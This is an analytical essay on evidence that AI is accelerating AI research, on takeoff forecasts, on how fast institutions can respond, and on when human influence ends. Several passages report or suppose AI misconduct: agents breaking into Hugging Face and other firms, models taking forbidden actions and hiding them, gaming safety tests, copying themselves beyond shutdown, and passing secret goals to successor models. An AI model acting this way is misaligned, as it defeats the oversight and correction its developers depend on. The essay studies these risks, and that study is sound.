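METR obtained such data in 2026. From August 12 to October 29, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

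METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

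Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent improvement look too large, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

A single large jump could also look like a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic leaping ahead with Mythos and then continuing at the old pace. The unreleased models that METR included do not fit that pattern. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterwards, and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the scores quite well. The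 difference matters for forecasts because a steeper trend may continue, whereas a jump does not recur every year.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

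Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. It also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions, and that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague reviewed that person's work.

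Even so, METR's account is much better evidence than Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two but the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

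This threshold matters because, under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI is a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### Why a doubled pace takes much more than doubled labour

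In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping each researcher if progress has really doubled. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Researchers are only one source of progress. Suppose that chips and algorithms normally contribute half each. If the contribution from chips stays the same, the contribution from algorithms must triple to double the total.

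Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments count equally, and the supply of chips for experiments does not grow any faster, improving algorithms three times as fast takes nine times the labour, because progress rises with the square root of labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this and for the uncertainty in every step, Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. Self-reports are weak evidence, but these two rough estimates come from different information.

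Faster progress uses up ideas sooner, so a fixed amount of help from AI cannot sustain the new pace for long. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would be fast at first and then gradually slow. So if Anthropic really has kept up a doubled pace, AI's help must have grown. But Anthropic's staff and supply of chips were growing too. METR's assessment is evidence that the pace is faster and that a feedback loop contributes to it. It does not establish that the loop could keep accelerating without those other inputs.

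### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop in September 2026, before METR published its assessment. They measure capability with the ECI, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. In their model, progress keeps accelerating on its own if

return to research × extra research effort per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1.

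The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the supply of chips, which gives a return of ln 3/ln 3 = 1. Points per unit of efficiency is the number of ECI points AI gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient (an increase of one in the natural logarithm). Cunningham and colleagues take this number from computing power, because models trained with 2.7 times as much computing power score about 6.5 points higher.

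The condition then becomes

extra research effort per point > 1/6.5 ≈ 15%.

Suppose a new model is one point better and lets a company do 15% more research. The extra research eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds another point. If each point raises research effort by less than 15%, it leads to less than one further point, and progress slows unless the company adds staff or chips.

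Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's poll suggested. On those assumptions, each point raised productivity by 9%, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. That would make the loop a little over half as strong as it needed to be. A roughly twelvefold increase in productivity over the same 16 points would have met the condition.

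Each input could be wrong by enough to change the answer. The return to research comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the first and largest stage of training. One estimate for the whole training process has efficiency rising tenfold a year, which would make the return 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%. The loop would then already be strong enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year, because companies now use far more AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort were growing sixfold a year while efficiency still tripled, the threshold would rise to about 25%.

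The 6.5-point figure depends on better algorithms having the same effect as more computing power. It may also be out of date, because researchers have little data on the computing power behind models released since 2024.

The 9% is probably too high as an average over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimated their gains. The fourfold uplift also refers to human labour, while the condition concerns total research effort, including experiments. If labour and experiments count equally, four times the labour amounts to only twice the effort, or 4% per point. The loop would then have to be about three and a half times as strong.

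But an average can hide a recent rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If all of the benefit had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

We can use the newer self-reports to check whether the figure has risen. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in March and about a twelvefold uplift by November. That threefold rise would meet the threshold of 15% per point only if the models had gained no more than about seven points in between. According to dprkay, the recent trend in METR's graph is 29 points a year, or about 19 points in eight months, which means uplift rose by about 6% per point. This estimate is rough, because Anthropic's index is not identical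 to the public one and the two reports may have asked different questions. But it gives no sign that the loop had passed the threshold, even though the pace of progress had doubled.

### The sceptical estimate

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, is more doubtful that the loop would turn into a runaway. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in late September, Naam (2026) uses Cunningham and colleagues' model and concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects it to progress extremely quickly by the standards of almost any other technology.

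Cunningham and colleagues' paper also suggests another method, which can produce a gap of about this size. It multiplies the share of research spending used to run AI researchers by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Older studies estimate that measure at between 0.15 and 0.3 per ECI point. No company publishes the spending share. If that share were a tenth, each point would raise research effort by 1.5% to 3%, which is a tenth to a fifth of the threshold.

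But AI labour's share of research spending can rise. With the higher value of 0.3, the loop would sustain itself once that share reached about half, while with 0.15 it would fall just short even if AI labour took up all the spending. So Naam could be right about the loop in September 2026 but wrong a year or two later, particularly if OpenAI's hundredfold increase is typical.

Naam also argued that progress showed no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment has weakened this argument, since it includes models that outsiders could not see. His argument that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace has held up better, and Cotra's calculation relies on the same mechanism. Naam noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and said he could well be the next to do so.

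Diminishing returns may be sharpest where AI works alone. Cunningham and colleagues mention that agents left to optimise an algorithm can quickly run out of improvements they know how to find. Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up is impressive, but the amount of waste that can be removed from a program is limited.

### Whether chips hold progress back

The most important unknown in all these estimates is how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and chips changed with the relative price of the two. Researchers and chips can probably replace each other if companies buy far more chips per researcher when chips become cheaper, but companies need both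 if the mix barely changes.

Their two models led to opposite conclusions. In the simpler one, labour and computing power could replace each other, so a large number of AI researchers could keep progress going with a fixed supply of chips. The other model took into account that useful experiments become larger as frontier models do, and in it labour and computing power could not replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. The data covered only four companies, all of which were adding both people and chips, so better statistical methods would probably not have settled the question.

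Experiments use a lot of computing power. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute went into the final training of models it released. By another estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour also accounted for a third of research output, instead of the half that Cotra assumes, improving algorithms three times as fast would take 27 times the labour, more than double what Anthropic's staff report. Either labour matters more than its share of the cost, or something else produced part of the speed-up.

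METR's assessment gives some evidence against a tight bottleneck. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought reasons that if research needed chips and labour in fixed proportions, extra AI labour could hardly have helped, because the supply of chips was not growing any faster. But progress about doubled, which rules out the strictest version of the bottleneck. Chips could still become the limit later, which Davidson always thought more plausible.

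Algorithmic progress may also depend on chips because some improvements help only when a model is large enough. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithmic progress made frontier-sized models about 2.5 times as efficient each year but small ones only 1.5 times. If the supply of chips stopped growing, progress might fall to the lower rate, which would raise the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration from 15% to about 42%.

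But researchers may have found so many improvements for large models because they expected to build them. If chips became scarce, they would presumably look for improvements that don't require more chips. No leading company has run the experiment that would settle this, which is to stop adding chips and let AI continue the research.

### Forecasts of takeoff

Forecasts of how fast AI will take off differ mainly in their assumptions about these unknowns. Eth and Davidson assumed that past software progress came mostly from research effort and less from a growing supply of chips. They gave no date for full automation.

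Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would follow, using wide ranges for the initial speed-up, the difficulty of finding new ideas and how much software could still improve. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The three-year forecast could come true without continuing acceleration, since a steady pace slightly more than three times the old one would be enough.

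The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update five days after METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, credit AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, which means that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. This is close to the crossing date for AI research. They tried several methods:

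| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in Anthropic's share of automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run a full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

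All the forecasters now expect AI to reach this point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If the higher figure is right, AI would probably surpass people at AI research and at nearly all cognitive work less than a year apart.

The methods agree fairly well, but most draw on Anthropic's data, so an error in those data would affect several at once. Most also extend a recent trend without modelling how automation would change it. They forecast when AI will surpass people at AI research, but give little information about what happens afterwards. The full model does include feedback from automation, but even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Keeping only the runs that matched that speed-up leaves an unusual selection from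 a model that had just failed to predict it. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the forecast date moved later.

The group's forecasts have changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave only slightly earlier dates. Kokotajlo then thought there was an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, all the forecasters considered 2027 likely. Changing a forecast after surprising evidence is reasonable, but a date that moves by about a year in three months could move back. Anthropic has since delayed its next training run.

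Other forecasters were surprised too. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that by 2029 effective compute would be growing three times as fast. METR's 2026 estimate of a doubling at one company is less than that, but it makes both forecasts look low. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI would be able to build its own successor without human help.

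In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was a leading advocate of the view that takeoff would be gradual, with world output doubling over four years before it doubled in one. But in November 2026 he told Patel in an interview that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds that Christiano called for a pause until developers are much better at securing AI systems and making them do what people intend. Christiano was warning about what could happen if development continues, and a takeover would require AI systems to seek power as well as to improve quickly. METR's data are evidence about how fast AI systems are improving, but they provide little evidence about whether those systems would seek power.

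Davidson draws a more cautious conclusion from the same report. After reading METR's findings, he expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, but he considers an explosion afterwards only moderately more likely. He now considers the link from better models to more research labour much stronger than he did before. He is less sure that more labour can make up for a shortage of chips, which he thinks "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

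## How long people and institutions need to respond

Even a very fast takeoff would leave people able to intervene if they could respond faster still. The timing argument's third premise is that they can't. To respond, people have to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, and act on the decision until it takes effect. The window for intervention runs from the first sign that action is needed to the moment when action no longer works. A response therefore succeeds only if

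noticing + deciding + acting < window.

Suppose people need three months to notice a danger, a year to decide what to do and nine months to act, or two years in all. If they have only 18 months to respond, they will be six months late. Noticing the danger at once would save only three months, but cutting the decision from a year to three months would let them finish three months early.

### Noticing

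Even the people who run an AI system can be slow to notice what it is doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs of trouble well before OpenAI's agents attacked the platform on July 11. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the agents had apparently been loose online for days before someone stopped them. Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. About ten days after the intrusion, OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible, though it may have known before it told Hugging Face.

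Outsiders usually learn about new AI abilities after the developer does. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on February 24, 2026, and the company announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. Fist and Khan write that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, those six weeks would bring more progress than a year does now.

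A gradual acceleration is harder to notice than an attack. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR could not rule out a speed-up of only 1.3 times. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that people may struggle to agree that anything serious is happening if each advance is modest.

### Laws, orders and company decisions

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented example of how long a major AI law takes. The dates below come from the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) and its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the original deadlines for the duties that the EU postponed.

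| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | – |
| Parliament and Council agree on it | December 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 4 months |
| Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4 years 4 months |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
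| Duties begin for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring (originally August 2026) | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
| Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) | August 2028 | 7 years 4 months |

For general-purpose models, reaching agreement took half of the 64 months between the proposal and enforcement, and bringing the rules into effect took the other half. The law firm CMS attributes the later postponements to delays in writing technical standards and guidance, and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that would apply the Act. The EU postponed duties much faster than it created them. Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Commission proposed the amendment that postponed them in November 2025, and it was in force by the following July.

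The summer's security incidents were an early test of the new enforcement powers. By October the EU's AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face and three other firms. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open as early as December, five months after the attack on Hugging Face. They could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. But according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, since it has an exemption for research.

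In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that political institutions respond slowly compared with the pace of AI. He points out that four years earlier AI could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that it now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law. Amodei fears that even the measures governments have begun to take are "at least a year out of step" with AI.

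This is a fair description of ordinary legislation, but Congress can act much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 it passed a $2.2 trillion relief package two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. By then everyone could see the danger, and the government already had offices that could pay out the money. In an intelligence explosion, people might dispute the danger until late, and governments might have no agency that knew how to inspect a training run.

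A company can decide faster still. Early signs of unusual ability in Mythos Preview led Anthropic to hold a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use the model widely, according to its system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Within six weeks of giving staff wide access, Anthropic had decided against a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead gave access to about fifty organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

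Anthropic could decide quickly because it owned the model and needed nobody else's consent. But the decision did not bind other companies, and Anthropic expected them to build models with similar abilities soon. Restricting the release could give defenders extra time only until one of those companies released such a model.

The US government responded to Mythos eight weeks after its announcement, with an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" and to design a voluntary scheme that gives the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. It expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. An early draft had allowed 90 days of access, but technology companies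 pushed for less, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026).

At these speeds, the third premise is true of new legislation in a fast takeoff. The AI Act's 64 months (about 5.3 years) are longer than the 4.6 years in which AI would open a hundredfold gap if *q* and *k* were both 1, and with a higher *q* the law would come even later relative to that gap. The premise is false of decisions that a single company or president can make, but such decisions have so far been narrow or voluntary.

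### Carrying out the decision

Restricting Mythos Preview took no time, since Anthropic only had to hold back its release. Repairing the flaws it found was much slower. By May 22, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing*, open-source maintainers had repaired 75 of the about 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Repairing a serious flaw took two weeks on average. Several maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, said they were badly overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

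The figure of 75 somewhat understates the speed of repairs, because the usual 90-day repair period had only begun and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. But security was now limited by the number of people who could check the reports, write the repairs and get users to install them, rather than by finding flaws.

Companies were much quicker with their own code. In three weeks they fixed more than 2,100 flaws with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. The comparison is rough, because the 2,100 may include many minor flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to these companies not having to wait for outside volunteers. People could therefore shorten the acting stage before any danger appears, for example by paying maintainers or making updates automatic.

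### Rules agreed in advance

People can also make many of the decisions beforehand. A legislature could pass a law that takes effect only when AI reaches a stated capability. Once tests showed that a model had reached it, the developer would have to comply immediately, without a new debate.

People may agree more easily on such rules than on immediate restrictions. Fist and Khan suggest that people who disagree about AI's future could compromise on a threshold. Someone who expects the automation of AI research to stall would lose little by accepting the rule, because they would expect it never to apply. Forethought proposes agreeing on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI has taken over half the work of machine-learning researchers.

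A rule's threshold has to be low enough to leave time to act. In the growth equation with *q* = 2 and *k* = 1, a rule that takes effect when AI is half as capable as the best people leaves two years before AI is a hundred times as capable as them. A rule that takes effect at parity leaves one year, and one that takes effect at twice human ability leaves six months. An action that takes nine months could therefore be finished in time if it started at parity, but not if it started at twice human ability. With *q* = 1, the same three thresholds leave 5.3, 4.6 and 3.9 years, so a misplaced threshold would do much less harm.

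A rule written early may also miss the danger that appears later. Anthropic had a written safety policy with capability thresholds, but according to the system card, the policy did not require the restriction on Mythos Preview. Readers of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether this was a flaw in the policy. One view was that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. A commenter replied that the policy might be meant for more general dangers, while Anthropic restricted the model because of a specific threat. On either view, Anthropic's judgement at the time, rather than its policy, protected the public from Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

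Amodei says this problem is why Anthropic at first asked governments only for transparency. He expects that with a fixed list of requirements, a company could spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that hardly matter while the list omits some of the largest risks. He now wants the law to require outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power, for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated R&D. The government could block a model that failed. Legislators would decide in advance who may stop a release, but not exactly what the testers must look for.

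Any capability threshold also needs a reliable test, and good tests become harder to make as AI improves. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests that they no longer showed how capable it was, so the company relied increasingly on staff impressions. Late in the process, it discovered that it had been at risk of underestimating the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not compressed two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed a similar threshold. When a company and its outside reviewer disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold, the decision takes longer.

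People can repeal or rewrite a rule before it applies. *joanv's Shortform* points out that Anthropic updated its safety policy on February 24, the day Mythos Preview went into wide internal use. The timing may be a coincidence, but a company that writes its own rules can always change them. Laws offer more protection, but they can't guarantee it. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that President Trump revoked a compulsory federal review in January 2025 and that the similar review of June 2026 is voluntary.

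### AI that helps people respond

The same AI that leaves people less time to respond could also help them respond faster. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to help end the July attack within two days of detecting it. In a project that Fist and Khan describe, Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. Forethought expects AI to forecast the effects of policies and to help rivals negotiate. Two countries could give secret information to AI negotiators that would report only the agreed deal and delete everything else.

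AI can't speed up every part of a response equally. Suppose a treaty takes two years, one for analysis and drafting and one for persuasion, votes and ratification. AI that did the first year's work ten times as fast would shorten the total to about 13 months. Even faster AI couldn't bring it below 12 months unless people also changed how they persuade and vote.

Forethought imagines the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. People would have had as little time for each development as if they had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day during the real century. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Even if people responded in time, they might respond badly. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

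### What to prepare before an explosion

If AI will soon be very useful, people could leave some problems until it can help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses which problems can wait.

| Task | When to start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing a small group from using AI to seize a country | Now | AI may make this possible before it can help prevent it, and the group would then control later AI |
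| Norms for autonomous weapons and resources in space | Now | Governments are setting precedents that could last for decades |
| Treaties and new institutions | Now | Negotiations can take years, even with AI's help |
| Choosing leaders and teaching them about AI | Now | Terms of office last years, and people learn slowly |
| Organising AI researchers to refuse dangerous work | Now | They lose this power once AI can do their jobs |
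| Searching for new medicines by hand | Wait | AI may soon search much faster |
| Preparing for nanotechnology | Mostly wait | It will probably arrive late, when better AI can help |

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country thinks it has a one-in-five chance of controlling everything after an intelligence explosion, and it values any share of power at the square root of that share. A guaranteed fifth is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth only 0.2, so the country should prefer to share. But once it has won, keeping everything is worth 1 and giving up a fifth would leave it with only 0.89, so it no longer has a reason to agree.

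By the same arithmetic, the winner would gain by breaking an earlier promise. Forethought acknowledges that it is very hard to make such promises credible, and hopes that AI could help enforce them. An early agreement would therefore help little unless the countries also built a way to enforce it that the eventual winner could not switch off.

### Help that comes too late or cannot be trusted

Dangerous abilities may arrive before useful ones. A computer can score attempts at hacking much more easily than attempts at diplomacy, so AI will probably become good at hacking first. Fist and Khan note that AI can already design working virus genomes. AI might also quickly design a vaccine or a better mask, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

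Forethought proposes making AI help available sooner. Developers can collect data for training AI on safety and policy work, and governments can remove rules that stop officials from using good models. In 2025, officials in sensitive parts of the American and British governments could not easily use the best AI available to the public. If a danger is due in ten months and useful AI advice in twelve, getting the advice three months sooner would make it available a month before the danger. This would not help officials who ignored good advice, and Forethought observes that officials often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology.

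People can use help from an AI they don't trust only if they can check its work. A computer can verify a formal proof, and programmers can test a software fix. But nobody can quickly verify an AI's judgement that a rival will keep a treaty, or that the next AI system is safe to build. Anthropic found that its models rarely took forbidden actions and, more rarely still, seemed to conceal having done so. It also found that it had risked overestimating how reliably it could monitor its models' written reasoning.

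joanv doubts that the tests behind the safety experiment are robust. An AI that exploits a flaw in a safety test can get an excellent score without making anything safer, and people would have to examine the work themselves to find out whether this had happened. If AI finished a safety project in a week but people needed three months to check it, they couldn't rely on it until they had finished checking.

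## When human influence would end

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the deadline for responding is the point of no return, not the day when AI systems take control of governments and armies. The point of no return is the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it much. It could come years before anyone puts a superhuman AI to work.

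Kokotajlo was thinking of career plans. Someone who expects AI to take over in 2040 might start working in 2028 toward a senior government post that takes ten years to reach, expecting to get there in time. If the point of no return comes in 2035, they would reach the post in 2038, three years too late.

### The point of no return

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a company has built a superhuman AI and still keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to give it human goals. Competitors will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The only defence against their AI would be the first company's AI, which is just as untrustworthy. A takeover might take several more years, but people could no longer prevent it.

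His other two examples involve much weaker AI. Ordinary AI systems might spread through the economy and earn so much money that nobody could win a vote to slow them down, while their abilities improved faster than the methods for controlling them. Or AI might become very good at persuasion and little else. Factions with the most money and data would then dominate public debate, and governments and AI companies would stop listening to warnings.

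These two situations are less final than the first, because politics can change quickly after a shock. In the autumn of 2010, Germany extended the lives of its nuclear plants. The following March, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, and by the end of June the German parliament had voted to close all of the country's nuclear plants by 2022. Opposition that looks overwhelming is a point of no return only if no such shock comes while people still have time to act on it.

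The philosopher Toby Ord had made a similar point about human extinction. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he dates an asteroid catastrophe from the last moment when people could have launched a mission to deflect the asteroid or started storing enough food, even though the deaths may come much later.

Ord's example also shows that there can be several such moments. Suppose that an asteroid one kilometre across will hit the Earth in ten years, that a deflection mission takes eight years and that storing food takes two. People then have two years to start the mission and eight years to start storing food. An asteroid ten kilometres across has a thousand times the mass, and according to Ord, none of the proposed deflection methods would work on one. By the time anyone saw such an asteroid, it would already be too late to deflect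 it, but people could still store food.

One reader of Kokotajlo's post turned this into a general objection, arguing that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of actions. For example, a dropped ball speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second. A net that can stop a one-kilogram ball moving at 9.8 metres per second will therefore work only during the first second of the fall, and a net twice as strong will work only during the first two. The point of no return depends on the net, so nobody can use it to decide how strong a net to buy. The reader also doubted that real events have a single date "when it all went wrong". People may have lost a little influence when OpenAI was founded, a little more at each later step, and some long before computers existed.

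Kokotajlo agreed that the date depends on who is acting, and replied that his definition had always referred to a "we". He also meant a loss relative to the influence people have today, so the point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone. It can't be in the past, however much influence people have already lost. His post had mentioned that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years ago, but the reader thought this deserved to be the main point instead of an afterthought.

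The reader is right about the concept, but the objection barely weakens Kokotajlo's advice, because anyone choosing between plans already has a particular actor and action in mind and can work out a date for them.

In a hypothetical case, a company begins training an AI in October 2029, and by January 2030 the AI surpasses the best people at AI research. The AI has goals of its own. On July 1, 2030, it copies itself to computers that nobody can trace, and after that nobody can shut it down.

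| Who acts | Action | Time needed | Must take effect by | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Invent a test for hidden goals and persuade the company to use it in training | 3½ years | October 2029 | April 2026 |
| Researcher | Persuade the government to draft a law | 1 year | January 2029 | January 2028 |
| Government | Pass a law that lets it shut down dangerous AI, and use it | 18 months | July 2030 | January 2029 |
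| Government | Order a shutdown under a law it already has | 1 month | July 2030 | June 2030 |
| Company | Shut the AI down | 1 day | July 2030 | June 30, 2030 |

None of the latest start dates is the crossing date, January 2030. By December 2026 the researcher is too late to invent the test, but could still help by going to the government. The company keeps its influence longest, but to use it, the company would have to know in June 2030 that something was wrong. The test that might have revealed this had to begin four years earlier.

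If a competitor is three months behind and building the same kind of AI, a shutdown by the first company only postpones the danger until October. The first company can't prevent the outcome alone, no matter when it acts, but a law covering both companies still could. This is the situation in Kokotajlo's example of the isolated AI.

### An end before the crossing, or without one

Human influence could also end early because of a fault in the AI systems themselves. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord describes how a model with secret goals could pass them on to a successor it helps design. That successor could do the same, corrupting a whole line of increasingly powerful models. A model could pass on its goals before it surpassed the best human researchers, as long as it did enough of the work and nobody checked it closely.

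Developers who discovered the fault could return to an older model they trusted, but they would lose more progress with every generation they had built since. If a company builds a new model every three months and finds the fault after four of them, it has to give up a year's progress while its competitors keep theirs.

Economic statistics might show nothing unusual when any of this happens. Kokotajlo compares the situation to European colonisation. The Aztecs had lost control of their future by 1521, and by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output did not speed up much until about 1850. Power can therefore change hands long before economic growth speeds up. But the Aztecs knew they were losing power, so the comparison is not evidence that the losers would fail to notice.

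If influence instead fades because companies and governments gradually stop needing people, the date when AI surpasses human researchers may hardly matter. An AI that never equalled the best researchers could still replace most clerks, tax inspectors and soldiers. People would face no deadline, but they would still have a reason to act early. If they lost 10% of their remaining influence every year, after seven years they would have a little less than half of what they started with.

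### Influence that outlasts the crossing

Human influence could continue long after AI surpasses people at nearly everything, if AI systems do what people want. Someone who asked such a system for a malaria cure and got one would have had far more effect on the world than most people have today. The timing argument's first premise would then be backwards, because more capable AI would give people more influence.

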